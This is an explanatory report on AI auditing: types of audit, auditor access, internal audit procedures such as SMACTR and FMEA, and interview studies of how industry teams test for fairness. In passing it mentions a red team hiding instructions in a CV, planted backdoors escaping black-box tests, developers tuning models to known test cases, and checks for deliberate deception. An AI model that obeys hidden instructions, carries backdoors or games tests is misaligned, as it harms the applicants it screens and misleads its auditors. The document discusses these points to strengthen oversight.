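# Independent external audits of AI systems: why they are rare, and how structured review differs from supervision by technical teams

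## What an AI audit is and who can carry it out

In an AI audit, someone other than the builder uses evidence to judge an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against stated criteria. Auditing is routine in finance, health care and food safety but still new in AI. Employers now use AI systems to sort job applications, banks use them in lending, and hospitals use them to flag patients at risk. The technical team, meaning the engineers and data scientists who build or run the system, still does much of the checking, and audits by outside bodies that the organisation does not control remain rare.

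In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) count an assessment as an audit only if the assessors are separate from the team that engineered the system, examine a specific target, and measure it against stated expectations. The assessors may work for the same company as the engineers. A paper on fairness in general does not qualify because it examines no particular system. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), practitioners at the audit firm BABL AI, are stricter about the expectations. They require criteria that an auditor can observe or verify and that are precise enough for a clear opinion on whether the system meets each one, which excludes criteria such as "The system should be fair."

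### Benchmarks, red-teaming and impact assessments

Several other kinds of check resemble audits and often supply evidence for them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but somebody still has to decide what score is good enough for a particular use. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. It yields examples of failure, though a red team that finds none may have lacked skill or time.

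An impact assessment surveys the harms a system might cause and the people it might affect, and the organisation usually carries it out itself. Canadian federal bodies, for example, must complete one before they deploy an automated decision system; in 2024 the form had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. Lam and colleagues distinguish assessments from audits by their output. An assessment produces an open list of risks, while an audit must produce a finding, such as a pass or a fail. The boundary is not settled, however, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) classes the impact assessments required by European data protection law as internal audits.

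For a tool that ranks job applicants, a benchmark might measure how often its rankings match those of experienced recruiters, and a red team might hide instructions in a CV to see whether the tool follows them. Staff writing an impact assessment would list the groups the tool could disadvantage. An auditor would check whether the tool meets a given requirement on selection rates, and could draw on all of this work.

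### Internal, contracted and independent audits

In an internal audit, employees of the organisation who did not build the system review it. In a contracted audit, the organisation chooses and pays an outside firm to review it. In an independent audit, the reviewer is an outside body whose appointment, pay and right to report do not depend on the organisation, such as a national audit office or a university group with its own funding. These three types are also called first-party, second-party and third-party audits. "External audit" covers any audit by outsiders, whether or not the organisation hired them.

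Writers use labels such as "external" and "independent" inconsistently, so a reader still has to check who hired the auditor. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo yearly audits by firms that the platforms hire, and it describes those firms as "independent auditors". Birhane and colleagues class the same firms as internal, because they count any auditor under contract to the audited organisation as internal. Cen and Alur class them as external and keep "third-party" for auditors whom the organisation did not hire, such as regulators and journalists. Lam and colleagues accept a paid firm as external only if there are strong safeguards against conflicts of interest. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) count as external auditors the "notified bodies" that EU member states designate to check certain high-risk systems.

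An audit done under contract with the company being audited can still be useful. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, and bans on selling other services to the same client and legal liability for false assurance limit the conflict of interest. These safeguards have limits, however. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Auditors without a contract choose their own targets and methods but struggle to get information, and Birhane and colleagues note that they are exposed to corporate retaliation and to attacks on their methods once they publish.

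### The stages of an audit

An audit has six stages: scope, criteria, access, testing, report and response. A review is structured if the organisation sets out these stages in writing, names reviewers who did not build the system, requires records and specifies how findings will be acted on. Without a structured review, the technical team uses its own judgement at each stage.

Setting the scope of an audit means naming the system and the harms to look for. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool whose interface splits candidates across several pages, so that those on the first page are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. A technical team that sets the scope alone can easily limit it to the model it built and leave out the page layout, a possible source of bias.

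Criteria turn a concern into something an auditor can check. One of the most exact in use is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 20 of 100 in another. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. Under the "four-fifths rule" customary in the United States, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this result needs an explanation. The ratio alone does not prove discrimination, because a tool that treated both groups alike would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten with samples of this size. With 1,000 applicants in each group and the same rates, chance would not be a plausible explanation.

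Even a measure this exact leaves choices open. "Selected" may mean invited to interview or hired, and the records may cover one year or three. Lam and colleagues want the audited organisation to justify such choices to an auditor who knows the subject. A technical team working alone can make them after seeing the figures, and may in good faith prefer the version of the measure that its system passes.

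Access is what an auditor may see or use. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Test sets, hand-made attacks |
| Grey-box | Some inner information as well, such as the probabilities behind an answer | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
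| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and the ability to train it further | Automated searches for failures, study of how the model reaches an output, tests for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, deployment details, results of internal tests | Tracing a fault to the data or to a design decision |

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other kinds. Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. In their view, only queries to the finished model give firm evidence about the system people will encounter, because the same training data or procedure can produce many different models. They add that one black-box test can be used on many systems. Casper and colleagues answer that nobody can try every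 input, so black-box tests can miss rare failures and planted backdoors. They also argue that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased.

The two positions are closer than the second paper's title suggests, since Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than queries. The access an auditor needs depends largely on the criterion. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from the tool's past outputs and the applicants' recorded sex or race, but no number of queries can establish that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Access is hardly a problem for a technical team checking its own system, because it can already inspect any part of it. But the team also controls what anyone else may see, and outsiders cannot repeat its work.

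An auditor can test an AI system directly or verify evidence from tests the organisation has run. Lam and colleagues favour verification, partly because it is cheaper at scale and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves would be vouching for their own work. They concede that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. When the builders both run the tests and judge the results, there is neither independent testing nor independent verification. Casper and colleagues add that developers who know the test cases can adjust a model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

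The report sets out the scope, the finding on each criterion and the auditor's opinion. It should also give the level of assurance, which is how confident the auditor is that the criteria are met. Financial auditors distinguish "limited" assurance from "reasonable" assurance, which is stronger. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that assess AI models, propose four levels for companies at the frontier of AI. The lowest takes a few weeks or months and focuses on one system. The highest, which is not yet feasible, would require continuous checks that can detect deliberate deception. Organisations commonly let the audited party correct factual errors before publication. A technical team that reports only to its own managers faces no such formalities, and Verma and colleagues observe that outsiders rarely see even the results of internal audits.

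The last step is the response, which may be a repair, a restriction on use, a withdrawal, a penalty, or nothing. This step is hardest for the technical team, because the people who found the fault may also have a launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their scope or sign off early. A structured review cannot remove that pressure, but it specifies in advance who must act on a finding and leaves a record if nobody does.

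### The three lines inside a company

The three lines model is an established way for large companies to separate builders from checkers. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies it to AI providers, placing the department that develops and operates the system in the first line, risk management in the second, and internal audit in the third. The second line, which in many companies includes compliance staff, advises the builders and challenges their work, but it belongs to management, while internal audit reports to the board. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account.

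The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body that publishes the standard version of the Three Lines Model, issued a revised text in July 2026. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) says that a head of internal audit who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards to protect the audit function's independence. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure is unchanged and that internal audit still may not take over management's decisions.

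The three lines of defense model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75% of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. He found no good study of whether it reduces risk, and no sign that the big technology companies had adopted it, although all of them seemed to have an internal audit function. He also relays the criticism that the second line may not notice that it sees only what the builders choose to show it. This applies directly to AI, because a compliance officer who cannot read the code or query the AI system has little means of finding out.

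### Auditing a system and auditing an organisation's controls

An auditor can examine a system's behaviour or the controls around it, such as who may approve a release, whether their approval is on record, and who is told about incidents. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound finding about a company's flagship product may reveal little about its internal models, and that a finding can go out of date when engineers loosen a filter or connect a new tool. An audit of controls is broader and its findings stay current longer, but a company can follow every step of its procedure and still release a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.67. Lam and colleagues therefore combine the two in their criteria for hiring software, which call for the selection figures, a risk assessment and proof that a named party is accountable for bias.

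### What to ask of any audit

The word "audit" covers so much that judging a particular one requires knowing who chose and paid the reviewer, what criteria the reviewer applied, what access the reviewer had, what the public could read, and what followed. Casper and colleagues cite earlier research that found algorithmic audits were commonly limited in scope, independence, access, professionalism and disclosure. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies and also examined the work of regulators, journalists, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some audits led to the accountability the auditors sought, and that product recalls, redesigns and policy changes were fairly uncommon.

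## Technology companies where the development team checks its own work

At many technology companies, the engineers who build an AI system also decide whether and how to check it for harm. Outsiders know about this largely from studies in which researchers asked those engineers about their work. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 such studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. The reviewers searched for peer-reviewed papers published from 2018 to August 2025, and the earliest they found date from 2019.

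The evidence consists mostly of what practitioners say about themselves. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Participants from the United States appear in 130 of the studies, participants from the UK or elsewhere in Europe in 62, and participants from Asia in nine. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well but review it as insiders. Most of the studies concern systems that predict or classify, with much less attention to generative AI. The reviewers call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

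### From individual advocates to dedicated roles

The change over these years is clearest in fairness testing, which checks whether a system gives some groups of people worse results than others. Many participants in the early studies had never done any. Teams that did test usually did so because one developer cared about the issue or because the public had already complained. Deng and colleagues relay accounts of developers who found biases "by happenstance" and of assessments that started as "water cooler conversations". Some companies told staff to respond to public scandals, and ideally avoid them, rather than actively look for bias.

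Studies published since 2023 describe more organised checking. Many practitioners now report in-house testing procedures, and companies have created jobs for responsible-AI engineers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Some companies have internal policies with compulsory checklists, or steering committees drawn from several departments. For a few practitioners, documentation is one of their performance targets.

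Attitudes have changed too. The best evidence comes from the researcher Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Most other comparisons use a different sample each time, so some of the apparent change may reflect who took part.

New roles and committees do not necessarily change the products. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the structures that regulators expect but otherwise operates much as it did before. They cite earlier research on American personnel departments, which grew more professional in response to anti-discrimination law without always changing how employers treated people. Many practitioners also fear that their own work is becoming a formality.

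More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the expertise or training for this work, and more than 120 report that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Both problems appear in studies from throughout the period. These counts show how often researchers encountered the problems, but they don't measure what share of companies have them.

Because this work ranks low, responsible-AI staff are few and often work to timetables and budgets that model developers or product teams set. Practitioners say this leaves time only for superficial tests. Leaders often resist the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups have the hardest time, since they are fighting to survive and rarely have anyone dedicated to the task. A legal duty to test, such as lenders face, does not solve the problem by itself. Deng and colleagues found that companies in regulated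 fields often formally required fairness testing but seldom assigned people with the skills to do it.

### How a team can test for bias and miss it

The lack of training shows in how practitioners use fairness toolkits, free software packages that measure fairness and offer ways to improve it. For *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), researchers asked 11 practitioners to think aloud while trying two toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, on education data. Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair simply by removing or ignoring such attributes, and none of the seven considered whether other data might stand in for them.

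A proxy, or stand-in, for a characteristic such as sex can reproduce the whole bias. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and 50 of the women but only 10 of the men have taken a career break. A tool that has no information about sex rejects everyone with a break and selects half of the rest, which is 25 women and 45 men. The impact ratio is 25 ÷ 45, or 0.56, far below the four-fifths mark. If the team has deleted the applicants' sex from both its records and the model, it cannot calculate the ratio.

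Removing the attribute can also increase bias. Suppose a career break predicts weaker performance among men but not among women. A model given each applicant's sex can learn this difference, but one without it may mark down everyone who took a break, most of them women.

Another error is to run every measure in the toolkit and report the ones that make the model look good. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Agathe Balayn and others, *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, which found that many practitioners applied all the available measures without understanding what they meant or whether they suited the case. These practitioners then used the measures they had picked to justify the model.

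Different measures of fairness can give conflicting results for the same tool. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in the first and 25 in the second. A tool selects 40 people from the first group and 20 from the second, all of them qualified. The tool is fair by the equal opportunity measure, which considers only qualified people, because it selects 80% of them in each group. But it fails badly on the impact ratio, which is 0.5 because the tool selects 20% of all applicants in the second group and 40% in the first. Either measure may be the right one for a given purpose. When groups differ in this way, a model usually cannot satisfy every measure, so the choice of measure can decide whether it passes.

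The toolkits also influenced what the participants tested. Seven had planned to predict a number, but five of them switched to predicting a category once they saw that the toolkits handled categories better. With education data, that could mean predicting whether a pupil passes instead of the pupil's grade. A fairness test on passes would then miss a model that underrates one group's grades, as long as the predicted grades stay above the pass mark.

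An exercise with eleven participants cannot show how common these mistakes are in real projects, but Deng and colleagues cite studies up to 2025 that found the same weak grasp of fairness measures. They also describe how data scientists using software that explains a model's outputs trusted charts they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour.

### Recommender-system engineers at seven large companies

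A recommender system chooses which videos, products or job adverts each user sees. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), Yan, Harvey and colleagues held interviews in 2022 with 11 people who build such systems at seven companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. Every participant's company already had a fairness team. Because of their date, the interviews may not reflect the more recent changes that Deng and colleagues describe.

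The engineers said they usually begin by requesting data, and the company's lawyers tell them which attributes they may not use. They then guess where unfairness might arise and devise measures to test those guesses, starting with ones that one engineer called "intuition-based". After building the model, they test it on stored data and search by hand for odd results. Next they release it for online testing with real users. The fairness team usually gets involved only at this stage, so apart from the lawyers, nobody outside the technical team typically considers fairness until the system is already making recommendations to the public.

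Most of the engineers could decide for themselves whether to act on the fairness team's advice. One explained that if the team advises removing a single feature (one type of input data), "normally we will simply do it", but anything requiring a lot of work needs a broader discussion. The easiest fix is therefore the most likely, and as the career-break example shows, removing one input does not necessarily remove the bias.

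All 11 spent 10% or less of their time on fairness and more than half building and validating models. They considered it an emergency when a system stopped working, but not when it treated people unfairly. Most were neutral about spending more time on fairness. One wanted to spend more but accepted the current share because the organisation gained more from improving the measures it considered important.

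A typical project produced more than five new fairness measures designed only for that system. Half of the engineers had trouble reusing measures from older projects because nobody had written down enough of the context. As a result, two systems at the same company may have to meet different standards, and a newcomer may not be able to find out why.

Yan and colleagues did not interview the fairness teams or the lawyers, who might give a different account. The people who agreed to take part spent little time on fairness, even though they were probably more interested in it than the average engineer, who may spend even less.

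### Development teams in 23 countries

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed a broader group of 26 people for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, covering projects in 23 countries and fields from banking to farming. Most worked in teams of 4 to 12. Some were researchers, so the results are not only about technology companies. The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it.

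| What participants described | Number out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Leaving fairness out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines | 16 |
| Treating fairness as negotiable in those decisions | 6 |
| Treating fairness as a core value in those decisions | 4 |
| Putting product features before fairness | 16 |
| Using no technique to promote fairness | 11 |
| Evaluating fairness little or not at all | 12 |
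| Using general performance measures, such as accuracy, in place of fairness measures | 11 |
| Using explicit fairness measures | 3 |

One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said that a model for COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to fairness because it mostly reflects results for large groups. If a system is right 95% of the time for nine users in ten and 60% of the time for everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 91.5%.

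An AI engineer in Ecuador described a model trained on American data that often failed to recognise people with dark skin. The company had its own staff create and label more data to correct the imbalance. But the engineer told the interviewers that "we don't measure fairness" and that the big concern was performance. Without measuring results for each group, the team could not know how well the correction had worked.

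Boufaied and colleagues found no meaningful differences between roles, levels of seniority or regions, and conclude that the weakness is structural and industry-wide. With only 26 participants spread across many countries, the study could easily have missed such differences. It does show that the problem extends beyond beginners and beyond any one country.

### What the team's discretion decides

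These companies let the development team decide even whether to test at all. In a survey in the toolkit study, five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it did not and 11 were unsure. Without such a process, a team that does no testing breaks no rule. It also has no bad results to explain, so its system can look better on paper than one that a more careful team tested and found to be flawed.

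A team that does test must choose which groups to compare, and its members tend to rely on their own experience. In the toolkit study, a former teacher saw that data on parents' jobs might matter, because what teachers know about a pupil's family can bias them. A team without a former teacher might have missed this. The choice is harder for recommender systems, where engineers described thousands of user groups, many with too little data. A team can't test them all, so someone has to decide whose disadvantage matters most. One engineer complained that the company had no convincing standard procedure for such trade-offs.

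The team also decides what result is good enough. The participant who accepted 80% accuracy used a different standard from another who worked on a chatbot. The second sent the chatbot the same query as if from Christian and from Muslim users, and called it fair if the results were equal. Balayn (2025), in *Harmful Impacts of ML*, likewise reports no common standard in what developers worry about or how they respond. A team that sets no limit before testing can see an impact ratio of 0.78 and decide that 0.75 is close enough. If it had set a limit of 0.80 in advance, it would have to address the result.

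What the team writes down determines whether anyone can discover such a decision later. Ten of the 26 people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed said their organisations had no official record of fairness requirements, and one said everything went through internal meetings. If a team tries six measures and records only the one its model passed, even an honest colleague who checks the file will find nothing wrong. Missing records also hurt the team, as the recommender engineers found when they tried to reuse their own companies' measures.

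Some of the people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed said they would extend a deadline to deal with fairness. One would deliver on time but tell the supervisor or customer that some fairness problems remained. This is a reasonable compromise only if the supervisor or customer has the power and the time to act. Teams have less freedom at launch than earlier in development, because senior managers often resist a delay. When time is short, engineers can usually decide on their own to test less, which leaves problems undiscovered, but they may need permission to stop a launch.

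### The case for leaving the checks to the team

It makes sense to give builders a large role in checking their systems, because they know how the systems work and general-purpose measures may not fit. Many of those measures suit a system that sorts people into a few categories, whereas a recommender system has to treat both buyers and sellers fairly and changes as people use it. One engineer told Yan and colleagues that the team had to devise its own formula because the problem was "really domain-specific". The fairness teams, by contrast, sometimes commented on designs that were already out of date.

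Builders can also act early. Deng and colleagues describe recent studies in which teams look for bias in the data while they are still deciding what the model should predict. A change at that stage may take a day's work, whereas an auditor who sees only the finished product may have to recommend rebuilding it. And builders can repair what they find. The recommender engineers release a system, watch how people use it, adjust their measures, correct the model and repeat. Some unfairness appears only in real use, so a single inspection before launch would miss it.

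Many of the engineers wanted to do this work well, and one called it "tiring but really rewarding". Detailed rules could turn the work into paperwork. Yan and colleagues doubt that fairness rules could be as rigid as legal ones and still work in practice. But more than 100 of the papers Deng and colleagues reviewed report that existing guidance and tools are too abstract for daily use.

These are strong arguments for letting the technical team run tests and make repairs, but weaker ones for letting it judge the results alone. People who know a system well have also got used to its faults, and one engineer admitted that repeatedly correcting a model with new user data risked "some confirmatory bias". A team that has the chance to act early may also not take it. Another engineer said it was "not rare" to detect further bias after deployment.

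The same engineers' dealings with company lawyers suggest that people outside the team can give useful advice early. The lawyers join when the engineers first ask for data, and they apply definite rules. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no'," one engineer said, adding that the lawyers explained the reasons and the risks. Engineers overwhelmingly praised this relationship, although it limited what they could build. They wanted the fairness team to join earlier too, and to bring guidelines as clear as the lawyers'. A company can arrange both through a written internal procedure and reviewers from several disciplines, but the reviewers will have little effect if the engineers can still ignore them.

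## Google's written procedure for internal audits

In 2020, nine researchers, eight of them at Google, published a procedure that a company can use to audit an AI system it is building. Their paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues), is the fullest early account of structured review in an AI company. It is a research proposal, and its examples involve an invented company and clients.

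Under the procedure, a dedicated team of employees checks a product against the company's AI principles before launch. Raji and colleagues call this work "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and contrast it with most AI development. They took much of the procedure from older industries. American makers of medical devices, for example, must keep a design history file that records how they designed, reviewed and tested each device. The AI auditors would compile a similar file.

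### The five stages

The procedure is called SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. An artifact here is a document or record that the auditors need or produce.

| Stage | What happens | Who takes part | Main documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm | Audit team, product team, ethics review board | Product requirements, ethical review, social impact assessment |
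| Mapping | Auditors trace who made each part and how it could fail | Audit team, people close to the development work | Map of the people involved, interview record, first failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Auditors check that the records are complete | Audit team, product and engineering teams | Checklist, model card, datasheet |
| Testing | Auditors try to make the system fail | Audit team | Test results, chart of ethical risks |
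| Reflection | Auditors compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs | Audit team, engineers, company leaders | Repair plan, design history file, summary report |

One of the invented clients wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer, but the ethics review board still asks who might be affected and how. Raji and colleagues want the board to hear from marginalised groups and from independent experts in the field where the system will be used, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

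During mapping, the auditors interview the people who worked on the booth and list ways it could fail. It might not recognise the smiles of some autistic people, or it might exclude customers whose culture expects a serious face in a formal photograph. The interviews also reveal choices that a performance score doesn't show, such as whether to treat missing a smile as worse than taking a photo without one.

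The auditors then collect the records. A model card describes how engineers built a model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. The booth's engineers trained their model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs in which 78% of the faces are aged 45 or under, so older customers are an obvious group to test. The model card also lists a possible misuse of the system, which is treating a smile as proof of happiness. If records are missing, the auditors can write them or require the product team to do so.

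In the testing stage, the auditors feed the model images designed to trigger the failures on their list. They find that the model works worse for under-represented groups, which conflicts with the company's fairness principle. Using face images also raises a privacy risk. The auditors rate each risk high, medium or low based on its likelihood and severity.

At the reflection stage, the auditors and engineers might agree to retrain the model on more varied faces, ask customers for permission on screen and leave the smile trigger off by default. The company could then approve the booth. The other invented client wants a tool that screens for child abuse. A false alarm from that tool could break up a family and a missed case could leave a child dead, so the company might delay or cancel the project.

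The procedure doesn't specify how similar the error rates for different groups must be. Raji and colleagues say only that suitable limits could be developed, as they have been in safety engineering. A principle such as "justice" is too vague to be an audit criterion in Lam and colleagues' sense, so the company would need to set numerical limits during scoping.

The company must also decide which systems to audit. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who assess or manage the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. Four of the six had formal ethics review teams or programmes, but the interviewees warned that coverage becomes patchy when reviews are optional. A product team that expects a bad result can choose not to request a review.

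### Ranking failures before they happen

The auditors decide what to test first by using failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways something could go wrong and ranks them. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) traces FMEA to a 1949 US military document and to Ford, which brought it into car making in the 1970s. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to apply it to the ethical risks of a large AI product.

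The analysts list everything the system has to do and how each function could fail. For each failure they write down the effect, the cause and the means of noticing it, and score these from 1 to 10. They then multiply the scores:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

The following scores for the photo booth are an illustration and do not come from the paper.

| Possible failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
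|---|---|---|---|---|
| The booth ignores the smiles of some groups | 6 | 5 | 8 | 240 |
| The booth stores face images without consent | 8 | 2 | 9 | 144 |
| The camera fires too early | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |
| A broken camera takes no pictures | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The detection score makes a large difference. Storing images and taking the photograph too early both score 16 for severity times likelihood, but customers notice a badly timed photograph at once and may never learn about a stored one. The booth's failure to respond to some customers is also hard to notice, because they may walk away without complaining.

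*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives an example with the same pattern. An unstable model scores 240, mainly because its errors are so hard to detect. A hardware failure in the same system scores 5, because it is rare and staff would almost certainly notice it.

The scores are less exact than they look. If another reviewer gave the first failure 4 for difficulty of detection, its total would fall to 120 and the stored images would move to the top. Multiplying the ratings can also give a disaster a low rank. A failure that could kill someone but is very unlikely and fairly easy to notice might score 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, less than the score for a camera that fires too early. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, therefore advise auditors to use the numbers only to rank risks, never as a measure of safety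 or a pass mark.

Scoring is especially difficult for social harms. One researcher told Rismani and colleagues that with some ethical concerns "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". The method also examines a system part by part, so it can miss harm that arises from interactions between the parts, the users and the setting. Most interviewees liked its structure, but they had heard only a five-minute introduction that used a car tyre as its example. A product manager thought such methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

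### The case for auditing from inside

Raji and colleagues argue that internal auditors can see much more than outsiders. An outsider can often only query the finished product, whereas an employee can study the training data, earlier versions of the model and the engineers' records. In the photo booth example, the datasheet showed the shortage of older faces before anyone ran a test. An outsider would have had to guess that age mattered and collect enough photographs to check.

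*A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) shows what auditors lose without such access. Its researchers examined the social network from outside, using only part of its code, and listed the dead ends they reached. They compare this list to what remains of SMACTR's mapping and artifact collection stages when auditors can't talk to engineers or see undisclosed settings.

The other main advantage of internal audits is that they can take place before launch, while the company can still redesign the product or abandon it. Outside audits usually take place after launch, when a system may already have harmed people. Internal auditors can also recommend changes to how the company develops all its products, and their records can help outside auditors later if the company releases them.

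Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and that audits can turn into "acts of reputation management". The auditors report mainly to colleagues, so the public may never hear about a serious fault. In aviation and finance, internal audits are only one of several required checks. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses US government agencies, adds that internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review, even when nobody puts pressure on them.

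### Use of the procedure since 2020

Outsiders know little about whether Google or any other large company has used the whole procedure on its own products. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, points out that neither regulators nor researchers can inspect their internal risk practices. The lack of published audits therefore reveals little about how many audits companies carry out.

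The best-documented use is in medicine. Liu and colleagues adapted the five stages for developers of medical AI and hospitals that use it. Their main example is an audit of a system that detects hip fractures in X-rays. According to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022), the system found 95.5% of fractures, compared with 94.5% for the best radiologist. It was also right about 99.5% of the X-rays without a fracture, compared with 97% for the doctors.

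The audit team reviewed the system's individual errors and found that many involved abnormal bones, for example in patients with Paget's disease. The team then labelled every hip in the data that had abnormal bones or joints. The system was wrong in 50% of these cases, compared with 2.5% overall. This was a serious weakness, but the group was too small for it to show in the average. The system had also missed an extremely obvious fracture.

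Hospital staff usually can't retrain a model, but they can restrict its use. For the hip-fracture system, Liu and colleagues suggest further monitoring and, if it confirms the problem, no longer using the system for patients with deformed hips. They warn that such a restriction could leave some groups with worse care.

This audit is good evidence that the procedure can find faults that don't appear in headline figures. But it covers one system, and researchers published the results, so it can't show how a company would treat a finding that threatened a product launch.

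There is more evidence that people know about the procedure than that they use it. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes both the original and the medical version in its survey of existing methods. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing AI as part of larger systems, found that 65.5% of the documents it reviewed proposed a new approach instead of applying an existing one.

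### A permanent audit department for frontier developers

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent department that would examine the whole company, including its models, the security and monitoring around them, and how managers and the board make decisions. They found little evidence that anyone currently checks the wider controls at frontier developers, where most outside work tests particular models.

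Gomez and colleagues consider three ways to staff the department. Employees know the company and can work inside its security systems, but outsiders may feel that the company is assessing itself. Staff who come from a safety team might also have to audit controls they designed, so they would need a cooling-off period. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive material and may have a conflict of interest if it also sells consultancy. They favour the third option, an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

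The head of audit would report directly to the board, which would also approve the audit plan. In the 2020 procedure, by contrast, the auditors present their findings to company leaders and the product team. Reporting to the board makes it harder for an executive to suppress a finding, though it helps only if the board is willing to act. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the most serious risks, and to give the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code does not say that an internal audit department has to do this.

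Other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a company could release three between one annual audit and the next. Gomez and colleagues think a yearly audit is enough for slow-changing matters such as the board's oversight. They suggest more frequent audits of the riskiest areas, especially after a serious incident, and special reviews lasting six to eight weeks when an unexpected problem appears. Software could check some controls continuously. More auditing also takes up more of the time of engineers and safety staff.

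The auditors would need organisation charts and board minutes to see who is supposed to make decisions, and written procedures to see how controls are supposed to work. They would need interviews and incident records to learn what people actually do. Gomez and colleagues cite audits related to Boeing's 737 MAX that found staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. The auditors would also need logs, test results and sometimes model weights to check the technical controls.

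Giving auditors access to a model's weights is risky because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Companies can reduce the risk with secure rooms, time limits and monitoring. If a company still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues say the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check. This is a proposed design, and the paper reports no trial of it at a frontier developer.

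### What written guidelines add

Companies can use published guidance instead of inventing their own procedures. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including risk assessments, regular internal audits and the correction of problems. A company can hire an outside body to certify that it meets the standard.

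Guidelines like these can make results easier to compare. If a company defines a measure once and applies it to every hiring tool, managers can see which tool does worst. Written rules can also require the kind of records that the recommender-system engineers lacked. They can require a response to the findings too, for example a written reply to each one from a named manager, with a date for the repair.

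General guidelines can't specify how much risk is acceptable for a particular product, and NIST leaves that choice to each organisation. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI but does not guarantee the quality of any one system.

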